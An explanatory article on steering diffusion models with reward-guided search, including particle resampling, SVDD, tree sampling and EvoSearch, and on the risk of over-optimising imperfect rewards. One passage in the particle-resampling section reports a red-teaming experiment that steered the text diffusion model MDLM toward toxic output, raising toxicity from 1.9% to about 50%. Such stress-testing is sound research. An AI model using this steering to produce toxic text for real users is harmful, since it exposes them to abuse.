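# Evolutionary selection for steering diffusion models toward high-reward samples, and the risk of over-optimising the reward

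## Diffusion sampling, reward functions and the distribution being aimed at

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, video, molecules or other data by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. It learns from a large collection of examples, and its samples resemble them. Users often want something more specific, such as an image that matches a written prompt or a protein that binds tightly to a given target. If a program can score how well a finished sample meets that goal, researchers can use the score, called the reward, to steer the generation.

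One way of steering a diffusion model is based on biological evolution. A program scores a population of candidates, copies the best, varies the copies and repeats, while the network's weights stay fixed. This requires only numerical scores, so it works with almost any reward. Like every method that pushes hard on an imperfect score, it risks over-optimisation, in which the score can keep rising after the samples have stopped getting better.

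### From noise to sample

Training begins by spoiling good data. Take a clean sample x_0, such as an image stored as an array of numbers, and an array ε of the same size filled with independent standard Gaussian noise. The forward process mixes the two:

x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε

As t runs from 0 to T, α_t falls from 1 to about 0 and σ_t rises from 0 to about 1. At α_t = 0.8 and σ_t = 0.6, for instance, the image is still visible under heavy noise. At t = T, only the starting noise x_T remains. The arrays between x_0 and x_T are the intermediate states. In many image models, x_0 is a compressed code for the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

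The network receives x_t and t and is trained to estimate the noise ε in x_t, with a penalty on the squared error. Many combinations of clean sample and noise produce the same x_t, so no network can always be right. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that the best estimate under this penalty is the average of ε over all those combinations.

Generation runs the other way. Each denoising step estimates the noise, works out the clean sample which that estimate implies, and then puts back slightly less noise than there was before. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, gave a single update rule that covers a whole family of samplers. For schedules where α_t² + σ_t² = 1, it reads:

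x̂_0 = (x_t − σ_t ε_θ(x_t, t)) / α_t

x_{t−1} = α_{t−1} x̂_0 + √(σ_{t−1}² − s_t²) ε_θ(x_t, t) + s_t z

Here ε_θ is the network's noise estimate, x̂_0 is the implied clean sample, z is fresh Gaussian noise and s_t sets how much of it is added. (Their paper writes α_t for the quantity that is α_t² here, and σ_t for s_t.) The two noise terms always have a total variance of σ_{t−1}², the right amount for step t−1, so s_t changes only the split between old noise (ε_θ) and new noise (z). One particular positive value of s_t gives the original sampler of denoising diffusion probabilistic models (DDPM), and s_t = 0 gives the deterministic sampler DDIM. Both use the same trained network.

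Under a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the final image, and two copies of an intermediate state finish as the same image. A search therefore gains nothing by copying a promising state halfway through unless something perturbs the copies. Under a noisy sampler, the copies diverge on their own. Deterministic sampling is useful to a search in a different way. Song and colleagues found that DDIM runs from the same starting noise share high-level features even when the number of steps differs, so the starting noise behaves somewhat like a code for an image, and a search can look for good codes.

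Each denoising step requires one call to the network, known as a function evaluation, which is the usual unit for comparing methods. DDPM typically takes about 1,000 steps per sample. DDIM can skip most of them, and it produced samples 10 to 50 times faster in wall-clock time. The steps for one sample must run in sequence, but different candidates can run in parallel. A population of 16 candidates with 50 steps each takes 800 function evaluations, and restarting those candidates from the midpoint takes 400. This count excludes the computation for the reward, which is small for a neural scorer but can account for most of the total when the reward comes from a detailed physical simulation.

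### Giving a deterministic flow model a noisy sampler

Many recent image and video generators are flow models. They commonly use the linear schedule α_t = 1 − t, σ_t = t, with t between 0 and 1, and their network outputs a velocity u_t(x_t), the direction in which the state should move. Sampling means following that velocity backwards from t = 1 to t = 0, which is an ordinary differential equation with no randomness after the start. He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search*, point out the consequence for their search method, EvoSearch: every x_{t−1} computed from a given x_t is identical, so there is nothing to select among. Their remedy, which they take from earlier work, replaces the equation by a stochastic one. With time still running backwards and g_t as the chosen noise strength, it is:

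dx_t = (u_t(x_t) − (g_t²/2) ∇ log p_t(x_t)) dt + g_t dw

The term dw is a small random kick. The gradient ∇ log p_t, called the score, points toward states that are more probable at noise level t. This score is unrelated to the score that a reward assigns. Random kicks alone would spread the states too widely. *BayesFP* (2026) explains that the extra term moves them back toward dense regions at exactly the rate that cancels the spreading. Individual paths change, but the distribution of states at every t stays the same. For the linear schedule, the score can be computed from the velocity as −(x_t + (1 − t) u_t(x_t)) / t, so it doesn't require a second network.

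*Inference-Time Scaling for Flow Models via Stochastic Generation and Rollover Budget Forcing* (2025) was, by its own account, the first work to make this conversion from a deterministic to a noisy sampler to widen a search. The two samplers are exactly equivalent only in theory. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) names two sources of error in practice, imperfect training of the network and finite step size, and these affect the two samplers differently. In a toy problem with two Gaussians, *Stochastic Sampling from Deterministic Flow Models* (2024) found that the deterministic sampler underestimated the spread of the data. The noisy samplers avoided that bias, but their estimates fluctuated more. When a search on a flow model beats plain sampling, the change of sampler may therefore have increased or reduced the gain, so a fair comparison also runs the noisy sampler without the search.

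### Predicting the finished sample from an intermediate state

A reward applies to finished samples. To judge a half-denoised state, a program can run all the remaining steps, or it can take the shortcut already contained in the update rule and score x̂_0. The shortcut rests on Tweedie's formula, which *Tweedie Calculus* (2026) traces to a 1956 paper by Herbert Robbins that credits Maurice Tweedie. The formula gives the average of an unknown clean value as the noisy observation plus a correction, and the correction depends only on the density of the noisy observations. In the present notation:

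E[x_0 | x_t] = (x_t + σ_t² ∇ log p_t(x_t)) / α_t

The score equals minus the average noise divided by σ_t, so this equals x̂_0 when the network is perfectly trained. One network evaluation at any point in the process therefore gives an estimate of the finished sample.

The guess is an average over the finished images compatible with x_t, which makes it a poor input to the reward early in the process. Suppose half of those images show a dog on the left and half show it on the right. The average shows two faint dogs and earns a low reward, even though either finished image might earn a high one. A better network would not help, because the blend is the correct average. In symbols, the reward of the average, r(E[x_0 | x_t]), differs from the average of the reward, E[r(x_0) | x_t]. A learned reward adds a further problem, because it was trained on sharp, finished pictures and its output on a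 blurred one means little.

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran 40 denoising steps from several random seeds and scored the one-step prediction along the way to see when the scores became informative. Up to step 15, the scores were uniformly low. Between steps 15 and 30, the good runs began to stand out, though not reliably, and only after step 30 did the scores generally separate good runs from bad ones. The plot shows a single landscape prompt, so the exact thresholds deserve little weight, but the pattern fits the averaging argument. It is also a problem for search. According to Lai and colleagues, the early steps set the global structure of the image and the late ones add detail, so much of the composition is already settled by the time the one-step prediction becomes reliable.

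### The rewards

Five rewards recur in experiments on images, and two of them predict human preference. One of these two, ImageReward, takes a prompt and an image and returns one number. Xu and colleagues trained it on 136,892 comparisons, covering 8,878 prompts, in which annotators had ranked images made for the same prompt. The training follows the Bradley–Terry model, which *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes as the common choice for preference data. It sets the probability that a person prefers image 1 to image 2 at 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_1 − r_2))), where r_1 and r_2 are the images' rewards. A lead of 1 point therefore predicts a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points predicts 88%. On 6,399 held-out comparisons, ImageReward picked the preferred image 65.1% of the time, close to the 65.3% rate at which two of the human annotators agreed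 with each other.

*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPSv2, a reward model with the same purpose that was trained on more data. The team collected 798,090 human choices among about 434,000 images, drawn from nine generators and a set of real photographs. They used the training portion to fine-tune CLIP, a network that converts images and texts into vectors so that matching pairs point in similar directions. The reward is 100 times the similarity between the prompt and image vectors. It agreed with human choices 83.3% of the time on its own test set and 65.7% on ImageReward's. The generators in the benchmark had average scores in a narrow range, from about 23 to 28, so half a point can separate two respectable models.

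CLIPScore uses CLIP without any preference data and measures only whether image and text match. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) designed it in *CLIPScore* to grade captions for a given image, whereas work on image generation fixes the text and varies the image. The formula is 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0), where c and v are the vectors of the caption and the image. Observed cosines ran from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor 2.5 rescales them to the range from 0 to 1. A dull picture of the right objects can score very well. On ImageReward's test set, CLIP similarity picked the preferred image only 54.8% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

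The LAION aesthetic score does not take the prompt as an input, so a search on this reward alone is not penalised for drifting away from what the user asked for. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, fitted the score as a linear function of CLIP's image vector, using people's ratings of photographs, generated images and logos on a scale from 1 to 10. More complex models had slightly lower prediction error, but Schuhmann preferred how the linear model ranked images, which he acknowledged was a subjective judgement. A search on this score may also drift toward a particular style, since the highest ratings in the training data went mostly to artworks.

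JPEG file size is an unusual reward. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) fixed the resolution at 512 × 512 pixels, so that the size of the compressed file depended only on the content, and rewarded either small files or large ones. Captions rarely mention file size, so users can't request it through a prompt. Few people want such images for their own sake, but the reward is a useful test because it is measured exactly. It involves no learned model whose errors could be exploited, so any damage to the picture comes from optimising file size itself.

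Gradient-based steering methods need a differentiable reward, meaning one for which it is possible to compute how the reward changes with each pixel. The four neural rewards are all differentiable, and Xu and colleagues used ImageReward's gradients to fine-tune a generator. Standard JPEG software is not differentiable, though *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) reports a reimplementation that is. The problem is harder in chemistry and biology. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that many useful rewards in these fields come from physics simulators or from hand-built molecular features that have no usable gradient. Evolutionary search doesn't need gradients, so it can use any of these rewards unchanged.

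### The tilted target

Maximising the reward outright is rarely what anyone wants. The highest-scoring array of pixels may look like nothing a person would call an image. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the model's own distribution. Write p_model for the distribution of ordinary samples and p for the distribution after steering. The aim is to choose p so as to maximise

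J(p) = E_p[r(x)] − α KL(p ‖ p_model)

where KL(p ‖ p_model) = E_p[log(p(x) / p_model(x))] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p has moved. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The number α, without a subscript, sets the price of moving and has nothing to do with the noise schedule α_t.

The best p has a closed form, and the derivation takes three lines. Write r(x) as α log exp(r(x)/α) and put both terms under one expectation:

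J(p) = −α E_p[ log( p(x) / (p_model(x) exp(r(x)/α)) ) ]

The product in the denominator does not sum to 1, so let Z be its sum over all outputs and define p_tilt(x) = p_model(x) exp(r(x)/α) / Z. Substituting gives:

J(p) = α log Z − α KL(p ‖ p_tilt)

The first term does not depend on p, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when p = p_tilt. The best distribution is therefore the tilted target, which is the model's own distribution reweighted by exp(r/α).

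Take a model with only three possible outputs:

| Output | Reward | Probability under the model | Tilted, α = 1 | Tilted, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| B | 1 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| C | 3 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.59 |

At α = 1 the weights before normalising are 0.70 × 1 = 0.70, 0.29 × e ≈ 0.79 and 0.01 × e³ ≈ 0.20. They sum to Z ≈ 1.69, and dividing by Z gives the fourth column. Expected reward rises from 0.32 under the model to 0.82, at a divergence of 0.30. At α = 0.5 expected reward reaches 2.07, but the divergence rises to 2.2. Always producing C would give the full reward of 3 at a divergence of log 100 ≈ 4.6. For α = 1 that makes J about −1.6, far below the 0.52 for the tilted target. The tilted target puts all its probability on C only in the limit as α goes to zero.

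The example also shows the risk of over-optimising the reward. C was rare under the model, but at α = 0.5 it is the most common output, 59 times as likely as before. That is an improvement if C deserves its reward of 3, but if the scorer overrated C, the tilt has amplified the error. The divergence penalty cannot distinguish these cases because it accounts only for how rare C was under the model. It does ensure that an output with zero probability under the model keeps zero probability, however high its reward.

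Multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten, so a value of α chosen for ImageReward has a quite different effect with HPSv2. *VaLoP* (2026), which uses the inverse λ = 1/α, notes that in practice users tune λ separately for each reward. Sampling directly from p_tilt is infeasible for images because Z is a sum over every possible output, so the methods in use work around this problem.

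One further quantity connects the target to the intermediate states. As *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) stresses, the reward exists only at the end of the process, while steering has to happen before the end. The link is the soft value of an intermediate state:

v_t(x_t) = α log E[ exp(r(x_0)/α) | x_t ]

The average runs over the finished samples that the unmodified model would produce from x_t. Uehara and colleagues show that if every denoising step weights possible next states in proportion to exp(v/α), the finished samples follow the tilted target exactly. Suppose a state leads to A or C with equal chance. Its mean reward is 1.5, but its soft value is about 2.36 at α = 1 and 2.65 at α = 0.5, because the exponential gives more weight to the better outcome. In practice nobody knows v_t exactly, so many methods substitute the reward of the one-step prediction, which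 has the early errors described above.

### The vocabulary of evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm works on a population, which is a set of candidate solutions. Here, a candidate can be starting noise, an intermediate state or a finished sample. Its fitness is the quantity the algorithm is designed to increase. For a finished sample, this is the sample's reward, and for noise or an intermediate state, it is the reward of the sample that results.

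Selection chooses which candidates become parents. EvoSearch uses tournament selection, which repeatedly draws a few candidates at random and keeps the best of them as a parent. Larger tournaments increase the selection pressure. In a population of ten, the top candidate wins 20% of tournaments of two and 50% of tournaments of five. Mutation perturbs one parent to make a new candidate, for instance by adding a little noise, and crossover combines two parents. The offspring form the next generation. Many algorithms also keep an elite of one or more top scorers, which pass into the next generation unchanged so that the best score found so far cannot be lost. With a noisy sampler, this protects an intermediate state less well than a finished sample, because the same intermediate state can lead to a different final sample the next time.

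Plain best-of-N draws N finished samples and keeps the highest scorer, so it has selection but no mutation or crossover. He and colleagues present their evolutionary search as a way of sampling from the tilted target, but its tournament rule uses only the order of the scores and does not include α. The search has no explicit divergence penalty, so how far it moves from the model's own distribution depends on the tournament size, the mutations and the number of generations.

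## Selecting among candidates without varying them

Selection alone can raise the reward a good deal. The methods below generate every candidate with the model's ordinary denoising steps and select only which candidates to continue or return. Because these methods don't use mutation or crossover, they are the baseline for judging what mutation and crossover add.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring of N finished samples. It works with any sampler, including a deterministic one, and doesn't require scoring unfinished samples.

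Best-of-N sampling is inefficient when good outputs are rare. Output C in the three-output example had a probability of 0.01 under the model. A hundred draws include at least one C with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and reaching 95% takes 299 draws. At 50 denoising steps each, that is about 15,000 function evaluations, nearly all of them used to finish samples that the program then discards.

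The program can pick one of the N finished samples at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/α), instead of always returning the top scorer as best-of-N does. As N grows, the distribution of the chosen sample approaches the tilted target. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and best-of-N is its limit as α goes to zero.

### Why exact values would give exact samples

To drop a poor candidate early, a program needs to know what an intermediate state is worth. The right quantity is the soft value v_t(x_t) introduced earlier, which for a finished sample is just the reward. It averages exp(r/α) over the finished samples that a state can become. That is the same as averaging over the next state and then over whatever follows from it, so the values at neighbouring steps obey a recursion:

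exp(v_t(x_t)/α) = E[ exp(v_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/α) | x_t ]

Now reweight every denoising step by the change in value:

p\*(x_{t−1} | x_t) = p_model(x_{t−1} | x_t) exp((v_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) − v_t(x_t))/α)

The recursion ensures that these probabilities sum to 1. The starting noise must also be reweighted, by exp(v_T(x_T)/α)/Z. When we multiply the probabilities along a path, each intermediate value appears in the exponent once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. This leaves the model's own probability of the path times exp(r(x_0)/α)/Z. Summing over all paths that end in the same x_0 gives the tilted target exactly.

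Even with perfect values, drawing from the reweighted steps takes a lot of computation. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyses rejection sampling, which draws from them exactly. The method proposes a next state from the model, accepts it with a probability that rises with its value, and repeats until it accepts one. If rewards lie between −b and b, this takes an average of exp(2b/α) proposals per step in the worst case. For rewards between −2 and 2, that is about 55 at α = 1 and more than 10¹⁷ at α = 0.1. Practical methods therefore draw a few states and choose among them.

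Madhow and colleagues also prove that if the estimated values are close to the true ones, reweighting steps by the estimates produces a distribution close to the tilted target. The guarantee weakens quickly as α falls, because their error bound contains the same factor exp(2b/α).

### What the usual estimates get wrong

Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diffusion Tree Sampling* that most methods estimate the soft value with two approximations. These methods first replace the soft value with the average reward of the samples that would follow, then replace that average with the reward of the one-step prediction x̂_0. The second replacement causes the problem of blurred averages described earlier.

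The first replacement undervalues states with a small chance of an excellent result. Suppose state S always leads to a reward of 0.5, while state R leads to a reward of 3 one time in a hundred and to 0 otherwise. Their average rewards are 0.5 and 0.03, but at α = 0.5 their soft values are 0.5 and 0.81. R should therefore get almost twice the weight of S, but a program that uses averages gives it less than half the weight of S. At α = 1 the soft value of R is only 0.17, and S gets more weight under both rules. The error matters most when α is small, which is the setting for users who want high rewards.

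Jain and colleagues measured the errors on two-dimensional toy problems, using 1,000 complete runs to establish the true values. The one-step prediction had high bias and variance, which generally grew with the noise level, and it was essentially random near the starting noise. Finishing a single deterministic run from each state and scoring the result was also inaccurate. This avoids the blur of the one-step prediction, but it shows only one of the many samples that the state could become.

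### Particle resampling

Particle resampling, which statisticians call sequential Monte Carlo, runs K candidates side by side and reallocates effort among them:

1. Draw K starting noises and denoise them with a noisy sampler.
2. At a chosen step, estimate the value of each state and compute a weight, exp(gain/α), where the gain is the rise in estimated value since the last check.
3. Draw K states from the current set, with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Strong states tend to be copied and weak ones to disappear.
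4. Continue denoising, and repeat the check at later steps.

The weight uses the gain in value because the previous resampling already accounted for the value up to that point. With four particles, α = 1 and gains of 0, 0, 1 and 2, the expected numbers of copies are 0.33, 0.33, 0.90 and 2.44.

The weights along a path multiply to exp(r/α) whatever the intermediate estimates were, so errors in early estimates cancel by the end. As the number of particles K grows, the distribution of finished samples approaches the tilted target even if the estimates are poor. This guarantee means little with four particles, because the program can't recover a state it dropped by mistake at step 20. Better estimates reduce the number of particles needed.

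*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) generalises the procedure as Feynman–Kac steering, named after a family of methods for simulating rare events. The method allows any weights whose product along a path is exp(r/α), and the paper compares three choices. The "difference" weight is the gain rule above. The "max" weight favours paths that have reached the highest estimate so far, and the "sum" weight favours paths with the highest running total of estimates. For "max" and "sum", a final correction restores the required product.

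With bounded rewards, the difference rule puts particles that reach the maximum early at a disadvantage, because they can't gain any more while lower-scoring particles still can. With four particles on the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, the max rule averaged 0.616 on GenEval, a benchmark of how faithfully images follow their prompts, against 0.578 for the difference rule. The max rule also left the particles less diverse.

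Their main image experiments used ImageReward, the max rule, α = 0.1 and 100 denoising steps, with resampling about every 20 steps. The program returned the best of the four final particles, so each run ended with a small best-of-N selection. GenEval is a held-out metric here:

| Model | ImageReward: one sample / best-of-4 / steering with 4 | GenEval: one sample / best-of-4 / steering with 4 |
|---|---|---|
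| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.23 / 0.80 / 0.93 | 0.441 / 0.546 / 0.549 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.19 / 0.74 / 0.90 | 0.448 / 0.524 / 0.546 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.37 / 0.89 / 1.01 | 0.510 / 0.617 / 0.629 |
| SDXL | 0.87 / 1.24 / 1.30 | 0.557 / 0.635 / 0.649 |

Best-of-4 accounts for roughly four fifths of the total gain in ImageReward. Resampling adds a smaller but consistent improvement and takes slightly longer. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, four steered particles took 17.4 seconds, compared with 15.6 seconds for four independent samples.

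The advantage is much larger when the desired output is rare. To test whether steering could expose dangerous behaviour, Singhal and colleagues searched for toxic text from MDLM, a diffusion model that writes by filling in masked words. A held-out classifier labelled 1.9% of ordinary samples toxic. Best-of-8 raised that to 10.8%, and steering with eight particles raised it to 48.3%. When steering scored 16 possible completions of each intermediate state instead of four, the rate rose to 51.7%.

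### Choosing separately for each sample

In particle resampling, candidates compete with one another, and after repeated rounds the whole set can descend from one ancestor. *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this competition with a method called SVDD, which builds each output independently. At every denoising step, SVDD draws M possible next states from the current one, estimates the value v of each, and keeps one with probability proportional to exp(v/α). By default, α is zero and SVDD keeps the state with the highest estimated value, which amounts to best-of-M at every step.

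SVDD can estimate the value of an intermediate state in two ways. The first scores the one-step prediction of the final sample and needs no training. The second trains a separate network on complete runs of the diffusion model to predict the final reward from an intermediate state. Because this network estimates the average reward, it avoids the error that comes from scoring a blurry one-step prediction, but it still undervalues states that have a small chance of leading to a very high reward.

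The experiments used M = 20 for images and M = 10 elsewhere, and gave best-of-N about the same computing time. On the LAION aesthetic score, the median was 5.62 for ordinary samples, 6.11 for best-of-N, 6.02 for particle resampling, 6.14 for SVDD with one-step predictions and 5.70 for SVDD with the trained network. The differences were larger in a chemistry task, where the reward was a simulated score for how well a molecule binds to the protein PARP1. There the medians were 7.15 for ordinary samples, 10.00 for best-of-N, 6.90 for particle resampling and 12.00 for SVDD with the trained network. Choosing at every step evidently does not always improve on best-of-N, and the result depends heavily on how well the value estimate suits the task.

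Treating each output separately makes SVDD less accurate, because no later comparison between outputs can cancel an early misjudgement. If the estimates are wrong, increasing M brings the samples closer to the distribution those estimates imply rather than to the tilted target.

### Keeping the whole search in a tree

Both SVDD and particle resampling discard the information from rejected states. Diffusion Tree Sampling, by Jain and colleagues, stores every state it visits in a tree. The root comes before the starting noise, each branch is one stochastic denoising step, and each leaf is a finished sample with its actual reward.

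The search starts each round at the root and moves down, choosing among the stored children with probability proportional to exp(v/α). When it reaches a state with room for another child, it draws a new one from the model, denoises it to the end and scores the result. The number of children allowed grows with the number of visits, so promising regions receive more branches. The search then updates the values of all the ancestors using the recursion above. At α = 1, a state whose two children have values 0 and 3 has a value of 2.36, as in the earlier example with outputs A and C. Adding a third child with value 0 lowers this to 2.00.

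Real rewards thus gradually correct the early decisions, where one-step predictions are least reliable. With enough rounds, samples from the tree follow the tilted target. One test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, steered an unconditional model to generate one class at a time, with a budget of one million function evaluations. The tree achieved an FID (a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better) of 0.195, compared with 0.313 for Feynman–Kac steering. On text-to-image prompts, a variant that always follows the most valuable branch matched best-of-N with up to five times less computation.

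Each round depends on the results of earlier rounds, so the method is harder to run in parallel than particle resampling. The tree also has a finite number of leaves, so a user who draws many more samples than there are leaves will get repeats.

### Are these methods limited to their initial candidates?

He and colleagues argue that best-of-N and particle resampling passively filter a fixed initial pool and have difficulty reaching new states. They point out that EvoSearch without its mutations and its search over starting noise is just particle resampling.

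With a deterministic sampler, copies of a state all finish as the same image, but with a noisy sampler they diverge. Singhal and colleagues found that SDXL particles with the same parent finished as different images, and that the images differed more with 200 denoising steps than with 100.

The later the program makes the copies, the less they can differ. Suppose the data is a single number with a standard Gaussian distribution, and the schedule is the usual one with α_t² + σ_t² = 1. Two copies of x_t, finished independently with a fully noisy sampler, then have a correlation of α_t². Copies made at α_t = 0.2 have a correlation of 0.04 and are almost independent. The correlation rises to 0.64 at α_t = 0.8 and 0.90 at α_t = 0.95. Resampling therefore keeps producing new samples, but their range narrows as denoising proceeds, and much of it is gone by the time one-step predictions become reliable.

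The objection applies less to the other two methods. SVDD draws new states at every step, and Diffusion Tree Sampling can return to the root for new starting noise at any time. But SVDD, like best-of-N and particle resampling, moves only toward lower noise, so it can't undo an earlier selection.

Lee, Bao and colleagues (2025) remove that restriction in *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Cyclic Diffusion Search* by adding noise to the best finished samples and denoising them again. In a toy problem with widely separated clusters, returning to timestep 20 in each of 25 cycles reached the goal in 26% of runs. Returning to timestep 40 raised this to 59%, but returning to timestep 60 lowered it to 7% because the larger jumps also destroyed earlier progress. Spreading copies of the samples over several noise levels reached the goal in every run.

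Some evidence from large models also favours mutating candidates, not just selecting among them. On the 12-billion-parameter flow model Flux.1-dev, He and colleagues found that best-of-N and particle resampling stopped improving after about 10,000 function evaluations, while EvoSearch kept improving. However, EvoSearch scores fully denoised samples, whereas particle methods usually score one-step predictions, so some of its advantage may come from better scoring rather than mutation.

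## Evolving a population of partly denoised samples

EvoSearch, the method of He and colleagues, creates new candidates as well as choosing among existing ones. It mutates the starting noise, then mutates intermediate states at a few later points in the run. Two methods for designing molecules, ChemGuide and DEMO, also vary partly denoised samples, but in quite different ways.

### One run of EvoSearch

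The user fixes two lists in advance. The evolution schedule gives the timesteps at which the program selects and mutates, and the population schedule gives the number of candidates at each stage. In one setting that He and colleagues tested on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 50 denoising steps, the program evolves at steps 50 and 40 with populations of 60, 40 and 50. The steps count down, so step 50 is the starting noise and step 40 comes after ten denoising steps. The run goes like this:

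1. Draw 60 starting noises, denoise them all to finished images and score the images. Save the 60 intermediate states at step 40 along the way.
2. Select parents from the 60 starting noises and make 40 new starting noises from them.
3. Denoise and score these 40 as well, again saving their states at step 40.
4. Select parents from all 100 saved states at step 40 and make 50 new states from them.
5. Denoise the 50 new states from step 40 to the end.

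Every saved state on the path to a finished image gets that image's reward. The 60 states from the first stage therefore enter the second selection without extra computation, and a candidate that was not selected in the first can still become a parent in the second.

The first population takes 60 × 50 = 3,000 function evaluations, the second 40 × 50 = 2,000 and the third 50 × 40 = 2,000. The total of 7,000 is enough to generate 140 ordinary samples, so the fair comparison is with best-of-140.

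Evolving at every step would take far more computation. With 50 candidates each time, it would need 50 × (50 + 49 + … + 1) = 63,750 function evaluations. It would also gain little, because consecutive states hardly differ. Late rounds need few function evaluations per candidate, since few steps remain. An example command in the code that He and colleagues published uses populations of 42, 26, 26, 26 and 30, and evolves after 0, 20, 30 and 40 denoising steps. Of its 5,000 function evaluations, the first 42 candidates take 2,100 and the last 30 take 300.

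EvoSearch scores finished images, so it avoids the errors that come from scoring blurred one-step predictions, as most particle methods do. But with a noisy sampler, an intermediate state could lead to many different finished images, and a mediocre state can get a high score by luck when only one of them is scored. In the earlier Gaussian example, if the reward is the final number, the state accounts for a fraction α_t² of the variation in scores, and the sampler's later noise accounts for the rest. At step 40, Stable Diffusion's schedule gives α_t ≈ 0.2, so the state would explain only 4% of the variation. Real images are more predictable because their large-scale structure survives heavier noise, but early scores are still a less reliable measure of a state than the sharpness of the finished image suggests.

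At each selection, EvoSearch copies a small number of elites unchanged and fills the remaining places with mutated tournament winners. It does not use crossover. He et al. report neither the number of elites nor the tournament size, so the selection pressure behind their results is unknown.

### Mutating the starting noise

The network learned to start from standard Gaussian noise, so a mutated starting noise should still look like a standard Gaussian sample. Simply adding noise to the parent would make the variance too large. EvoSearch shrinks the parent first:

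x_T^child = √(1 − β²) x_T^parent + β ε

Here ε is fresh standard Gaussian noise and β sets the size of the mutation. The parent and ε are independent and both have variance 1, so the child has variance (1 − β²) + β² = 1. The correlation between parent and child is √(1 − β²). He et al. used β = 0.3, which gives a correlation of 0.954.

The shrinking factor is important because it keeps a child's length, as a vector, typical of starting noise. For a 512 × 512 image, Stable Diffusion's starting noise consists of 16,384 numbers, and the length of this vector is almost always close to 128, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Without the shrinking factor, a child at β = 0.3 would have a length of about 134, which is eight standard deviations too long, so ordinary sampling would practically never start from it.

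At β = 0.3, a child is about a fifth as far from its parent as an unrelated noise array would be. At β = 1, the formula discards the parent and draws new noise at random. The best β depends on how quickly the reward changes as the noise changes. If a small change in the noise produced an unrelated image, mutation would be no better than drawing new candidates at random.

To check this, He and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of states from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and coloured each point by its ImageReward. Points with similar rewards clustered together. Moran's I, which is near 0 when neighbours are unrelated and near 1 when they are very similar, was 0.67 for starting noises and 0.80 to 0.82 for states after 10 to 40 denoising steps. These maps are only indirect evidence for the mutation, because independent noise arrays of this size all lie at almost the same distance from one another.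 Neighbours on a flat map therefore need not be as close as a parent and child.

### Mutating an intermediate state

An intermediate state is part image and part noise, so shrinking it as if it were pure noise would also fade the image. EvoSearch uses a simpler rule here:

x_t^child = x_t^parent + s_t z

As before, z is fresh Gaussian noise and s_t is the amount of noise that the sampler adds in an ordinary step. (He and colleagues write σ_t for s_t.)

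This rule gives the child more noise than the training examples had at that timestep. Suppose one step of the DDPM sampler raises α from 0.80 to 0.82. The noise in the new state should then have a variance of 0.328, but the mutation adds 0.044, bringing the total to 0.371, slightly more than the 0.360 before the step. The mutation therefore puts back roughly one step's worth of noise, but the network still receives the timestep of the cleaner state.

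He and colleagues defend the rule in an appendix. They argue that the sampler's own noise and the mutation together have a variance of 2s_t², which is what a noisier sampler would have added, and that users can choose how noisy the sampler is. But a noisier sampler also needs a stronger pull toward probable states, which the extra score term in the stochastic equation given earlier provides. The mutation adds noise without strengthening that pull, so the mutated states depart from the model's own distribution. This error is probably small, because the excess noise is only about one step's worth and later steps can remove some of it.

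For Stable Diffusion 2.1, He and colleagues say only that s_t follows the default DDIM configuration in Diffusers, a widely used software library. The common default for DDIM is s_t = 0. With that value the mutation would do nothing, and each child would finish as exactly the same image as its parent. In the run described above, the last 2,000 of the 7,000 function evaluations would only regenerate existing images. The experiments probably used a positive value, since the particle-resampling baseline also needs a noisy sampler, but the paper doesn't state one. This uncertainty doesn't affect the flow models, for which He and colleagues name a noisy sampler.

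Even with a positive s_t, this mutation may contribute little. An unmutated copy made at step 40 already receives fresh noise at each remaining step, so the mutation adds only a little more. He and colleagues did not test EvoSearch with either mutation switched off, so their experiments can't show how much each one contributes.

### Image results

The main test used DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 (865 million parameters) and the much larger Flux.1-dev. The budgets went up to about 60,000 function evaluations per prompt for Stable Diffusion, enough for 1,200 ordinary samples, and 10,000 for Flux, enough for 200. EvoSearch optimised either ImageReward or CLIPScore in separate runs. It beat best-of-N and particle resampling on the reward being optimised, and its scores kept rising as the budget grew.

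EvoSearch also did best when He and colleagues compared the methods by wall-clock time, partly because it calls the reward model once per finished image, while particle resampling calls it repeatedly along each path. The longest plotted runs took about 20 minutes per prompt for Stable Diffusion and 50 minutes for Flux.

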